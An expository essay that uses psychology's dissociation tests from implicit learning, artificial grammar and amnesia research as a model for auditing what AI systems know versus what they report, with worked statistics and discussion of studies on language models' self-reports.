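# Implicit learning and dissociation tests from psychology as models for AI audits

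## Why performance and report have to be tested separately

Implicit knowledge is knowledge that improves what someone does but that they do not state when asked. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1960s, and four cases are best known. In artificial grammar learning, people learn to sort letter strings by a rule they cannot describe. In amnesia, patients improve at tasks they do not remember practising. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual part of the brain correctly identify things they say they cannot see. In expert intuition, a skilled person reaches the right answer without being able to explain why. Showing any of these requires one test of what the person can do and another of what they can report. Much of the research is argument over whether the two tests were fairly matched.

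AI auditors, who examine AI systems for developers, customers or governments, have the same problem. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model still has hazardous chemistry knowledge that its developer tried to remove. If the auditor asks and the model answers wrongly or says it doesn't know, the auditor can conclude that the knowledge is absent only by assuming that the model states whatever it knows when asked. Neither people nor language models reliably do this. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, found that six language models could pick out, from four options, most of the words they had failed to produce in 21 attempts.

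### A native speaker and a grammar rule

English speakers agree that "red big dog" sounds wrong, but most don't know why, as The Conversation's *Beware the bad big wolf* points out. They follow a rule about adjective order that they could not write down. Ellis (1993) noted how odd it is that children absorb the rules of their first language without effort, while an academic discipline works to find out what those rules are.

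*An Exploration of Explicit and Implicit Learning of Rules* (Ayliff, 2006) describes and repeats a 1992 experiment by Green and Hecht. They gave 50 English schoolchildren twelve sentences with one underlined mistake each, such as "I know the farmer for a long time", and asked them to correct the mistake and write down the rule. The children got 96% of the corrections and 42% of the rules right. Ayliff's native speakers, who were university students in South Africa, scored 94% and 23%. More than four in five of them could correct the sentence about the farmer, but none stated the rule behind it. An examiner who had asked only for rules would have concluded that these students did not know how English tenses work.

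How much people can report also depends on how they are asked. In a second study in *Knowledge Sources in L2 Learning*, Ayliff (2006) had students correct twenty sentences and state the rules in their own words, then gave them the same sentences with a list of 50 rules to choose from. Among 60 students who had taken English at first-language level, the share of correct rules rose from 24% to 51%, while the share of correct corrections barely changed (94%, then 93%). The list apparently helped some students who lacked the terminology or had half forgotten the rule, though seeing the sentences a second time may also have helped. Even with the list, students corrected more sentences than they could match to the right rule. When they picked the wrong rule, they still corrected the sentence 88% of the time.

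### Two tests and four outcomes

Nearly every experiment in this field pairs a performance test with a report test. A performance test is a task on which a subject does better if it has the knowledge in question, whether or not it can state that knowledge. In a report test, the subject tries to state the knowledge or says whether it has it. *Measuring unconscious cognition* (Schmidt, 2008) explains the logic for experiments on vision. In the performance test, the experimenter flashes an arrow too briefly to see clearly, covers it with a second arrow, and times how fast people respond to the second one. If they respond faster when the two arrows point the same way, the first arrow affected them. In the report test, people try to say which way the first arrow pointed.

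Psychologists usually also control the subject's exposure to the material, which *Selecting for Learning Potential* lists before the two tests. They invent a new rule, so any knowledge of it must come from the experiment. An auditor rarely has this advantage, because a large model's training data may contain almost anything.

The tests of performance and report have to concern the same information, a requirement known as the information criterion. Schmidt describes a well-known study that didn't meet it. People responded faster to a digit when a hidden digit before it fell on the same side of five. The experimenters then checked awareness by asking whether a hidden digit had appeared, and whether it was a digit or a string of letters. Neither question tested whether people knew if the hidden digit was larger or smaller than five, which was the information that affected their response times.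 It is easy to make the same mistake in an audit. If a lending model's decisions vary with applicants' postcodes, its denial that it considers their age doesn't show whether it can report its use of postcodes.

With a matched pair of tests, four outcomes are possible.

| Performance test | Report test | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Succeeds | Explicit knowledge: the subject has it and can state it |
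| Above chance | Fails | Implicit knowledge, or a report test that was too hard |
| At chance | Succeeds | Knowledge that the subject can state but does not apply in this task |
| At chance | Fails | Ignorance, or two tests that were both too weak |

The third outcome was rare among Ayliff's students. In the first sitting, the first-language group stated 305 correct rules, and 304 of them came with a correct repair. The pattern was different for language models in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), which put them in scenarios where the right action depended on who knew what was in a container. The weakest models tested acted poorly, but they averaged 86% correct when simply asked whether a teammate knew the contents. A system's answers can therefore overstate, as well as understate, what it will do with its knowledge.

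A case from speech recognition shows how a result can move from the bottom row of the table to the second. Security researchers had built garbled audio commands that a speech recogniser could follow. They called the commands unintelligible to human listeners because nobody they tested could transcribe them. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, made clips by the same method and gave listeners two-choice questions. Listeners could tell which of two clips contained English, rather than the same clip played backwards, 71% of the time. They chose the word that completed a familiar phrase 68% of the time, and the answer to a spoken sum 65% of the time. The original researchers had made the auditor's mistake of treating a failure to report as a lack of ability.

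Here the two-choice question is the performance test and transcription is the report test, but in the arrow experiment a two-choice question was the report test. A task can serve as either, so readers have to check which role each task plays in a given study.

### Chance level and the binomial test

A performance test shows knowledge only if the score beats chance, which is what a subject with no knowledge would get on average. Chance is 50% with two options, 25% with four, and close to zero for a free answer. A subject who is only guessing can still score above chance by luck, so the tester needs to work out how often luck alone would produce a score that high.

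Take 100 two-choice items, of which a subject gets 65 right. Someone who guesses throughout has a probability of one half on each item, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$. A score of 65 is three standard deviations above chance. The exact probability of doing at least that well by guessing is

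$$P(X \ge 65) = \sum_{k=65}^{100} \binom{100}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.0018,$$

or fewer than two guessers in a thousand. Even 59 correct would have passed the customary 5% threshold. The number of items matters a lot: 13 out of 20 is also 65%, but a guesser reaches it about 13% of the time.

The score shows little about how much the subject knows. A subject that got 65 of 100 two-choice items right may have known 30 answers and guessed the other 70, getting half of those right, or it may have had a faint hint on every item. A good score also doesn't prove that the subject used the knowledge the tester had in mind. If the right answer was often the longer one, a subject that always chose the longer option would beat chance.

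The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. A language model set to give its most probable answer will give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so asking it the same question 100 times yields one observation.

Scores well below chance also matter. A guesser gets 35 or fewer right as rarely as 65 or more, so a score of 35 means the subject has the information but is using it the wrong way round. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Increasing power for detecting awareness* that this happens when participants consistently mix up the response buttons. Averaging these participants' scores with those of people who score above chance can make the whole group appear to lack the information. The researchers recommend adding a second test that detects departures from chance in either direction.

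### What counts as a report

A person's report can be a rule stated in words, a choice from a list of rules, a yes or no to "did you see it?", or a rating of confidence. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, separate reports that an experimenter can mark right or wrong, such as "the arrow pointed left", from reports of an inner state that nobody else can check, such as "I saw it clearly". The two kinds can give different results. In one experiment they cite, people were equally accurate under two conditions but said "seen" more often in one of them. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition* mentions that verbal reports can miss knowledge held with low confidence, and that people may forget what they knew before they are asked.

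Almost everything a language model produces is text, so an output counts as a report only when the prompt is a question about the knowledge, not just a task that requires it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran both kinds of test on 21 models. For the performance test, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. For the report test, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether a given sentence was acceptable. Models beat chance on both tests, but the two sets of answers agreed only weakly, with a kappa of around 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

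They then checked whether a model's answers contain information specific to that model. If so, the answers should predict its own string probabilities better than they predict those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour fitted other models about as well. A model's report can therefore be accurate about English, or about language models in general, without being evidence of how that particular model works.

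The report is sometimes the better measure. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) found that asking models about grammar gave worse results than reading their probabilities. In 2025, Song and colleagues found this only in models below 70 billion parameters, while larger models did better when asked.

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from them. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one probe to read whether a model knew that a mathematical problem was solvable and another to read what the model would say about it, and found that the network represented the two separately. A probe's output isn't a report, because it comes from a classifier the researcher built and not from the network's answer to a question. It isn't quite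 a performance test either, because the network may not use the information the probe reads.

A chess network outputs moves and an estimate of who is winning, and a protein model outputs amino acids or a folded shape. Neither can describe what it has learned, so an auditor can't give it a report test, and the lack of a report is not evidence of anything. The closest thing to an exception is the confidence score that some protein models attach to each part of a predicted structure, but it reports only the model's confidence. An auditor could add a second system that describes the network's activations in words, but the reports would then come from the second system. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a 2026 paper on systems of roughly this kind, warns against trusting the content of such an account before considering how it was generated. For these networks, the auditor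 has to rely on performance tests and probes.

### Reportability, consciousness and the costlier mistake

Most psychologists who run these experiments want to learn about consciousness. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, defines unconscious knowledge as knowledge that shows up in performance but that the subject cannot consciously access. Inferring unconscious knowledge from a failed report requires the strong assumption that the report test registers every change in awareness, however small. Schmidt calls this assumption exhaustiveness, and compares real report tests to an old barometer whose needle sticks until someone knocks on the case. Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about what a report measures. Some hold that people experience more than they can report, in which case even a perfect report test would miss part of their experience.

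An audit can leave all this aside. The auditor needs to know whether asking a system is a safe substitute for testing it. That depends on reportability, meaning whether a given set of questions brings out knowledge that the system uses. A model can fail to report something it uses whether or not it has any experience. A failure to report applies only to the questions asked, as Ayliff's list of 50 rules shows, so an auditor should record which questions the system failed.

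Researchers in the two fields also worry about different mistakes. Psychologists worry about calling knowledge unconscious when people could have reported it. Lublinsky and colleagues argue that weak report tests cause this error, because a test with little statistical power will often miss awareness. The error may be widespread. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Streicher, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes 16 brain-scanning studies that had claimed unconscious processing. These studies had typically shown that people's answers did not differ significantly from chance and that brain activity did, but had not compared the two measures. In a direct comparison, brain activity carried more information than people's answers in only 8 of 80 experimental conditions.

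An auditor's most serious error is usually to conclude that a system lacks knowledge it is using, since a developer may release the system because of that finding. To avoid this error, the auditor needs a stronger performance test, whereas the psychologist needs a stronger report test. An auditor who wants to claim that a model knows something it cannot report needs both, because the psychologist makes the same claim, and a badly worded question can make a model seem unable to report what it knows.

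## Artificial grammar learning and the dispute over what was learned

The psychologist Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967. In his experiments, people memorised strings of letters that looked arbitrary but followed hidden rules. Afterwards they could tell new strings that followed the rules from strings that broke them, but they couldn't say what the rules were. Other psychologists have repeated the experiment many times with much the same result, but psychologists disagree about what the people learned. If they learned something simpler than the rules, their failure to state the rules shows very little.

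### Reber's procedure

Reber generated the strings with a finite-state grammar, which is a set of states linked by letters. Each state has a few letters leading out of it, and each letter leads to another state or back to the same one. To make a string, the experimenter starts at the first state, picks any available letter, moves to the state it leads to, and repeats this until reaching a state where the string can end. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, printed all the strings they used, and the grammar in this table produces every legal one and none of the illegal ones.

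| State | Letters available | Can the string end here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | M (to 2), V (to 4) | No |
| 2 | T (back to 2), V (to 3) | No |
| 3 | T (to 7), R (to 4) | Yes |
| 4 | X (to 5) | No |
| 5 | T (to 2), V (to 3), R (to 6), M (to 7) | Yes |
| 6 | R (back to 6), M (to 7) | Yes |
| 7 | None | Yes |

The string MTVRXM is legal because M leads from state 1 to state 2, T loops back to 2, V leads to 3, R to 4, X to 5 and M to 7, where the string ends. VXRRT is illegal, although it differs from the legal string VXRRM only in its last letter. V leads from state 1 to state 4, X to 5, the first R to 6, and the second R loops back to 6, but no T leads out of state 6.

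Dienes and colleagues told their volunteers that they were taking part in a simple memory experiment, and showed them 20 legal strings for five seconds each. The volunteers went through the set six times, which took ten minutes. The researchers then revealed that the order of the letters followed a complex set of rules, but didn't explain the rules. They asked the volunteers to sort 50 strings, half of them legal, and then to sort the same 50 again.

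The volunteers got 65% right, where guessing would give 50%. A second group, who had also studied illegal strings marked in red, got 60%. Reviews give different figures for Reber's original result, 79% in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) and 69% in *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997). Later studies typically find about 65%.

People sorted every string twice, which also showed what kind of mistakes they made. Someone who knew some of the strings and guessed the rest would get a guessed string wrong twice about as often as wrong and then right. In the first group, people got 21% of strings wrong both times, and only about 15% wrong on the first pass alone or on the second alone. Some of their errors therefore came from mistaken beliefs applied consistently.

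### Stated rules and judgments of fragments

After the sorting, Dienes and colleagues asked the volunteers how they had decided, and urged them to report any rules they suspected, even doubtful ones, and any strings they could remember. The experimenters then applied each person's stated rules to the test strings, assigning a 50% chance of a correct answer when no rule covered a string. The first group's rules would have sorted 55% of the strings correctly, while the people themselves had sorted 65% correctly. People who stated better rules were no better at sorting (correlation 0.03).

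In the last task, the experimenter showed the beginning of a string, such as VX, and asked whether each of the five letters could come next. The first group got 64% of these questions right, while six people who had never studied the strings got 50%. Dienes and colleagues used each person's answers, weighted by confidence, to predict how that person would sort the whole strings. The predicted score was 63%, close to the actual 65%.

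The match was good for the group but looser for individuals, whose scores on the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.29, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance. Still, people who could not produce adequate rules could judge fragments well enough to account for their sorting. Dienes and colleagues thought the failure of free report suggested implicit knowledge, but they also gave a more ordinary explanation. Recognition is usually easier than recall, so people might have had a single store of explicit knowledge and retrieved less of it when they had to describe it without prompts.

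A second experiment tested whether sorting drew on implicit knowledge and free report on explicit knowledge. If so, distraction might harm one more than the other. Some volunteers therefore had to call out a random digit every two seconds while studying the strings. This lowered sorting accuracy from 69% to 62% and impaired free report equally. Telling people to search for rules instead of memorising the strings made no difference to either.

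Mathews and colleagues had tested free report another way in 1989. They stopped people after every ten strings and asked them to dictate instructions for sorting. Other people, who had not studied any strings, then sorted using those instructions. Dienes and Berry report that this second group beat chance but always did worse than the people who had dictated the instructions. The gap could partly reflect the second group's mistakes in following the instructions. In a study of a different task, people who got an almost perfect rule from the experimenters still reached only 60%.

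Researchers' conclusions often depended on which test they chose. According to *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, researchers who thought that some knowledge always stays unconscious typically relied on verbal reports, which resemble recall, while their critics used tests that resemble recognition. The critics also believed that the knowledge was far simpler than others supposed, and the paper suggests that this disagreement may matter more.

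### Shanks and St. John's two criteria

In 1994 Shanks and St. John reviewed the evidence for unconscious learning and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established it. They proposed two criteria for any study that infers unconscious learning from participants' failure to report what they learned.

The first, the information criterion, requires the experimenter to establish that both tests concern the same information. Shanks and St. John describe an experimenter who designs a task so that learning some information, *I*, will help. People improve at the task but cannot report *I*, so the experimenter concludes that they learned it unconsciously. But they may have learned something else, *I\**, that also helps. They might be able to report *I\**, and the experimenter would dismiss that report as irrelevant.

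The sensitivity criterion requires researchers who use a report test to show that "our test of awareness is sensitive to all of the relevant conscious knowledge". Otherwise, a person who draws on a single store of conscious knowledge in both tests could pass the performance test and fail the report test, because the performance test picks up faint knowledge that the report test misses. The result would look like a dissociation between two kinds of knowledge, but it would come only from the tests' different sensitivity.

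Free recall is known to miss some of what people remember. Shanks and St. John cite a 1978 study by Nelson, who gave people one memory test and then used a second to check only the items they had missed on the first. People recognized some items they had failed to recall, but recalled none they had failed to recognize.

An experimenter can meet the sensitivity criterion by showing either that the report test detects everything a person could report, which is very hard to do, or that it detects at least as much as the performance test. For the second approach, Shanks and St. John advise making the two tests as alike as possible, with the same materials and cues, so that only the instructions differ.

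They accepted that many studies had shown people can do things they cannot explain, but they objected to treating this as evidence of unconscious learning. An auditor still needs both criteria, to avoid asking about the wrong thing or asking in a way that brings out too little.

### Lewicki's seven-trial sequences

Shanks and St. John illustrated the criteria with a 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues. People watched a screen divided into quarters, A, B, C and D, and pressed a button to show which quarter contained the digit 6. In each group of seven trials, the digit appeared alone on the first six and was hidden among 36 digits on the seventh. Its position on the seventh trial depended on where it was on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6. For example, if it appeared in C, A, D and B on those trials, it would be in A on the seventh.

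Across 4,608 of these seventh trials, people found the digit faster and faster. They slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules to put the digit in the diagonally opposite quarter, so general practice could not explain the improvement. Yet nobody came close to reporting a rule, or could even say which four of the six earlier trials mattered.

To count as aware, a person had to give a complete sequence, meaning four positions and the seventh position that went with them. But people could respond faster without knowing any complete sequence, because the digit's position on the sixth trial alone helped predict its position on the seventh. If the digit was in A on the sixth trial, it was twice as likely to be in A or D on the seventh as in B or C. A person who had noticed only this, and looked at A and D first, would find the digit there two times in three instead of one time in two.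 If that person had told the experimenters "after A it's usually in A or D", the experimenters would have recorded a failure to report the rule.

The report test was also less sensitive than the performance test. While responding, people had the screen, keyboard, dividing lines and rhythm of the trials to prompt them, but they had none of these in the interview. They may also have thought that the experimenters wanted only rules, and so not mentioned anything less than a rule.

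One reply is that Lewicki and colleagues had tried hard to get the information. In a commentary published with the article, Rakover pointed out that they had run a pilot study in which they explained the structure of the rules and offered $100 for specifying even part of them, and nobody came close. This makes it unlikely that people weren't trying, but Lewicki and colleagues were still asking about the rules, not about the sixth trial.

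Reed and Johnson argued in another commentary on Shanks and St. John that a better-matched experiment is possible. They had people respond to a target that moved between four positions in the repeating order 121342314324. The next position can't be predicted from the last one alone, but the last two determine it. After 1 and 2, for instance, the target always goes to 1. Reed and Johnson then switched to another sequence with the same simple frequencies, in which 1 and 2 led to 3. People slowed down, so they had learned what followed each pair of positions. For the report test, people responded to three positions at a time, exactly as in training, and said whether the three belonged to the original sequence. They did no better than chance.

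Reed and Johnson concluded that the learning was unconscious. A similar experiment by Shanks and colleagues had found no evidence of unconscious learning, but it gave people 40 repetitions of the sequence, compared with 136 in Reed and Johnson's experiment, and no distracting task. Reed and Johnson's recognition test had just 24 items per person, and a short test can easily miss weak knowledge. It was still a much stronger test than Lewicki's interview, because it tested the information that had made people faster and gave them the cues they had learned with.

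### Fragments or rules

The letter strings have the same weakness as Lewicki's sequences. The illegal string VXRRT contains the pair RT, which appears in no legal string, so someone who had noticed which letters tend to follow which could reject it without knowing anything about states. TTVT is harder to reject because all its pairs are legal, but someone could still reject it by knowing that no legal string starts with T. MTVTT has only legal pairs and a legal beginning, so a person would need to know something about how strings end, or about runs of three letters, to reject it.

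Perruchet and Pacteau tested this in 1990 with strings from the same grammar. People who had studied whole strings rated separate letter pairs for familiarity, and of the 25 pairs they had seen, they rated only three as less familiar than any new pair. They were also much better at catching illegal pairs, as in VXRRT, than legal pairs in an illegal order, as in MTVTT. On a scale where zero is random responding, they scored 22 on the first kind of error and 7 on the second.

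Also in 1990, Servan-Schreiber and Anderson controlled which chunks people learned by printing the training strings with gaps, such as T PPP TX VS. At test, people accepted half of the illegal strings that kept these chunks intact but put them in the wrong order, and only 26% of those that broke up the chunks. They accepted just 70% of the legal strings they had already seen. A computer model that learned only chunks performed about as well as people.

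There is also some evidence of rule learning, though one result that seemed to be good evidence turned out not to be. In 1977 Reber and Lewis trained people on some of a grammar's strings and then gave them the rest as anagrams. The frequencies of letter pairs in people's solutions matched those in the whole grammar better than those in the training strings, so people seemed to have gone beyond what they had seen. But because the anagrams were the strings left out of training, solving them correctly meant using pairs that were rare in training. Perruchet and colleagues later trained people on isolated pairs, from which nobody could learn the grammar, and found the same pattern.

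Transfer to new materials is harder to explain away. People who have memorised strings in one set of letters do better than chance at judging strings from the same grammar in another set. In one series of experiments, studying letter strings helped people judge sequences of musical tones. The gain was only about five percentage points, and Shanks and St. John suggest that people could achieve it by noticing a few simple regularities, such as the first two symbols never being the same. That regularity holds in the grammar above, and a person could use it to reject MMVRX or its equivalent in tones. Dienes and Berry found that performance usually drops when the materials change, so at least some of the knowledge seems tied to the original symbols.

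People most likely learned many fragments and perhaps a little abstract structure. If so, it is irrelevant that they "could not state the rule", because most of them had no rule to state. But there is still a gap between sorting and free report. When Dienes and colleagues scored free reports, they counted any statement that could sort a string, including statements about letter pairs, and the reports still fell ten points short of actual sorting performance. The gap remains because free report was not sensitive enough to detect fragments that people remembered but did not produce without prompting.

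### Replies from Reber and Dienes

Reber and Winter answered that Shanks and St. John had to be wrong, because children learn their first language without being aware of what they are learning. They also rejected the idea that people must learn either fragments or rules. Reber had argued since the 1970s that people build abstract knowledge out of two- and three-letter chunks, and transfer to tones seemed to require more than the chunks themselves.

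Reber and Winter conceded that many report tests had not been sensitive enough, but they argued that a very sensitive test changes what it measures, because intensive questioning makes people work out what they know and so "squeezes" out of them an awareness they did not have while doing the task. Reber and Winter never claimed that implicit knowledge was impossible to report, only that people do not normally have it in mind. They also cited amnesic patients, who sort strings normally but are poor at recognising the ones they have studied.

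If a system states something only after long questioning, the auditor has learned that the knowledge can be brought out, but cannot conclude that the system would have volunteered it or mentioned it to a user asking an ordinary question. Perruchet and Gallego, who mostly agreed with Shanks and St. John, similarly argued that people's ability to retrieve knowledge when asked does not show that they retrieved it consciously while doing the task.

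Dienes and Perner accepted the evidence about fragments but thought the criteria ruled out too much. The better an experimenter matches the two tests, the harder it is to imagine knowledge that could help with only one of them. Suppose someone has unconscious knowledge of letter pairs. If the experimenter shows them pairs and asks which are familiar, that knowledge could produce the right answers. If it didn't, critics would say the person had never learned the pairs.

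Shanks and St. John admitted that their argument assumes only conscious knowledge affects the fragment tests, and that this assumption may be wrong. But they thought that without those tests researchers would have only verbal reports, which they considered too insensitive to settle the question.

Dienes and Perner proposed asking people whether they knew their answers or were guessing. If people sort strings better than chance while believing they are guessing, they have knowledge they are unaware of, even if they can choose the right fragment from a list. By 1997, Dienes and Berry agreed there was no convincing evidence that people had knowledge of letter grammars that cued tests could not bring out. They based the case for implicit learning on people's confidence in their answers instead.

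Dienes and Berry discussed one possible exception. Chan (1992) replaced the letters with symbols that people found hard to name. People could then sort whole strings using symbols in the middle, but tests of fragments detected knowledge only of the beginnings and ends. Dienes and Berry declined to call this unconscious knowledge, because people may have been responding to a property of the whole string, such as its symmetry. In that case the fragment tests measured the wrong information, as questions about rules had in the earlier experiments.

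### Three artificial languages for two language models

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, adapted three experiments of this kind for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, the latter trained for explicit reasoning. The models learned from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, and then answered questions about how they had decided. The designs and their problems are still useful, but both models are now old, and the experiments need repeating on current ones before an auditor relies on the figures.

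In the first experiment, the models read short passages with nine invented nouns. Five of the nouns took the regular plural ending *-ka* in one condition and three did in the other, while each of the remaining nouns had its own ending. The models then filled in the plurals of six new nouns. Ma and Xu ran each model 15 times per condition, five times for each of three passage orders. They set GPT-4o to give its most probable answer, so its five runs with the same order may have been nearly identical.

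| Use of *-ka* for new nouns | Five regular nouns | Three regular nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 65% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 5% |

When Ma and Xu asked the models how they had chosen and what patterns they had noticed, o3-mini named *-ka* as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs in the first condition and 7 of 15 in the second. In the second condition, the runs that named the ending also used it more than those that didn't. GPT-4o reported some regular pattern in six runs in the first condition and two in the second, but never correctly identified the ending.

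With five regular nouns, GPT-4o used *-ka* about twice as often as it would have by spreading its answers evenly over the five endings. In some runs, it described both *-ka* and another ending, *-po*, as regular. Ma and Xu marked these answers as failures, which is how Lewicki's team treated partial knowledge. This scoring can make GPT-4o seem unable to report what it knew, even though an answer that calls *-ka* regular includes information that could explain its use of *-ka*, whether or not the answer is right about *-po*.

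The second experiment used four-word sentences with two short marker words, each of which could go only with its own set of content words. In one version *alt* went with *deech* and *erd* went with *hift*, so "alt deech erd hift" was legal and "alt hift erd deech" was not. The models read 24 legal sentences and then judged 96 others, half of them legal. Each model did this 20 times, five times with each of four vocabularies.

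People in the original study quickly learned the word order but struggled with which marker went with which content word. GPT-4o made a different kind of error. It rejected every illegal sentence but accepted only about 60% of the legal ones, for roughly 80% correct overall. In its explanations, it identified the two kinds of word and part of the word order. In some runs it described only one of the two legal orders, which may help explain why it rejected so many legal sentences. It never described which markers went with which content words, and it couldn't correct sentences with the wrong pairing.

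GPT-4o had nevertheless rejected all the sentences with wrong pairings. The dispute over letter strings suggests a simpler explanation than the implicit knowledge of the pairing rule that an auditor might infer. The words *alt hift* never occurred together in the training sentences, so a model could reject them as an unfamiliar pair. To test this explanation, Ma and Xu would have had to ask whether *hift* could follow *alt*, as Dienes and colleagues asked which letter could follow VX.

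o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, legal or not, so it got only about half of them right. Many runs explained that they had accepted a sentence only if it exactly matched one of the examples. That fits their answers, since a model that demanded an exact match would reject most new sentences. When asked to correct faulty sentences, o3-mini succeeded almost every time, by pointing to particular training examples.

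This is the best agreement between report and behaviour in the study, but it is not conclusive. A model that rejected every sentence for some other reason would produce nearly the same answers, and could still give exact matching as its explanation afterwards. A stricter test would check whether the few sentences o3-mini accepted were ones it had been trained on. The explanations also varied between runs, and one attributed the judgments to "an overall impression rather than an explicit, rule-based system".

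*Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior in artificial grammar learning* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2020) reports the third experiment, which was the closest to Reber's. People sorted 480 strings as right or wrong, with feedback after each. Fifteen people learned an easier finite-state grammar and 15 a harder one. All failed to state any part of the rules. They sorted more accurately when given a diagram of the grammar, which suggests that they had not been using the full rules before.

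Ma and Xu gave GPT-4o and o3-mini 120 strings each, with 15 runs per grammar. Like people, both models improved with practice and did better on the easier grammar. GPT-4o was generally more accurate than o3-mini. Afterwards the models answered the same seven questions about the grammar that people had answered, and again did better on the easier one. The harder grammar was therefore harder on both tests, but this doesn't show that the models reported everything they used.

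The models' reports are difficult to compare with people's because people chose from a list of answers, while the models had to write their own, which is a less sensitive test. The two teams also disagreed about what the questions measured. Alamia and colleagues used them to test explicit knowledge, while Ma and Xu called the result implicit knowledge.

### Asking a model about what it uses

The information criterion requires an auditor to find out what drives a system's behaviour before asking the system about it. In the earlier example of a lending model whose decisions vary with applicants' postcodes, the auditor could discover this by changing one detail of an application at a time and seeing whether the decision changes. The auditor should then ask about postcodes and give credit for a partial answer, such as "I consider where applicants live".

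To meet the sensitivity criterion, the auditor should question the system in the setting where it works. For the lending model, that means giving it the same instructions and documents, showing it two applications that differ only in the postcode, and asking whether the difference would affect its decision. Asking it to "describe your lending criteria" in an empty conversation is equivalent to Lewicki's interview. The model has to produce the relevant factor without any cue, and it may treat the question as a request for general principles only.

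A free-text question can miss knowledge that shows up clearly in a model's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the log probability of a whole string is the sum of these:

$$\log P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}).$$

To test whether a model has learned the pairings in Ma and Xu's second language, a researcher could compare this value for "alt deech erd hift" and "alt hift erd deech". The two strings contain the same words, so the comparison doesn't favour a string just because its words are common. Suppose the model gives *deech* a probability of 0.04 after *alt* and gives *hift* 0.03, and the rest of the strings make no difference. The comparison then favours the first string, which is the legal one. Over a hundred such pairs, a model that usually preferred the legal string would score well above 50%,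 even if each preference were slight.

The same model might reject both strings when asked whether they are grammatical, because neither seems familiar enough. It might also say that it noticed no pattern. o3-mini likewise rejected nearly every sentence, so its answers can't show whether it found the legal sentences any more acceptable than the illegal ones. Its response criterion, the amount of evidence it required before saying yes, was too high for yes-or-no answers to reveal any difference.

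Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two strings is a very sensitive performance test. A free-text question is much less sensitive, so a gap between the two results could reflect only that difference. A fairer report test would show the model both strings, ask which one follows the pattern, and compare the probabilities of the two possible answers. Both tests could then detect a slight preference. This approach requires access to the model's probabilities, which an outside auditor may not have.

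Even then, the auditor cannot assume that string probabilities are the more sensitive measure, since the larger models that Song and colleagues tested did better when asked. The auditor can check a question by first trying it on something the model demonstrably knows and uses. If the question fails to bring that out, the auditor can conclude little from its failure to bring out the knowledge under investigation.

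## Amnesia, lesions and the inference to separate systems

Reber and Winter's defence of implicit learning relied partly on people with amnesia. Critics could attribute most results from healthy people to one test being easier than the other. Results from people with brain damage seemed to rule that out, because if an injury destroys one ability and spares another, the natural explanation is that the two depend on different parts of the brain. Psychologists built a theory of memory on this inference, and researchers who disable parts of neural networks now reason in much the same way. The inference is weaker than it looks, but researchers studying networks can check some assumptions that psychologists had to accept untested.

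### H.M. and the letter strings

In the 1950s a surgeon treated the seizures of a patient known as H.M. by removing parts of both medial temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. could barely form new memories of facts and events, though most of his other mental abilities were intact. Curtis (2017), in *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory*, recounts how the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a figure he could see only in a mirror. He improved gradually, although he could not remember the practice sessions. Milner, Corkin and Teuber reported in 1968 that he also got better at identifying words after studying them, though he could not remember the words.

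Cohen and Squire (1980) found that amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words about as fast as other people. This work led to the distinction between declarative memory for facts and events, which amnesia damages, and procedural memory for skills, which it spares.

Sorting letter strings isn't a motor or perceptual skill, so it was a good test of how far the spared learning extended. Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992), in *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia*, tested 13 amnesic patients and 14 controls. The patients sorted new strings as well as the controls did, but they were worse at recognising the strings they had studied.

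Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition*, tested 11 patients and 18 controls of similar age, education and vocabulary. People saw 23 strings for three seconds each, copied each one from memory, and then went through the set again. Five minutes later, the experimenters told them to judge 32 new strings, half of them legal, by "gut feeling".

| | Amnesic patients | Controls |
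|---|---|---|
| Parts of a short story recalled at once (out of 21) | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Parts recalled after a delay | 0 | 5.3 |
| Legal strings accepted | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| Illegal strings accepted | 43.8% | 41.5% |
| Strings sorted correctly (from the two rows above) | 59% | 61% |

In the same experiment, Knowlton and Squire chose test strings whose letter pairs and triples were about equally common in training whether the string was legal or illegal. The patients and the controls both still preferred the legal strings, so they had learned more than how often each fragment occurred, though they may have learned only simple things such as which letters can start a string. In a second experiment, the patients remembered the fragments less well than the controls. This counts against the view that people sort strings by consciously remembering fragments, because the patients sorted about as well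 as the controls.

### From a dissociation to two systems

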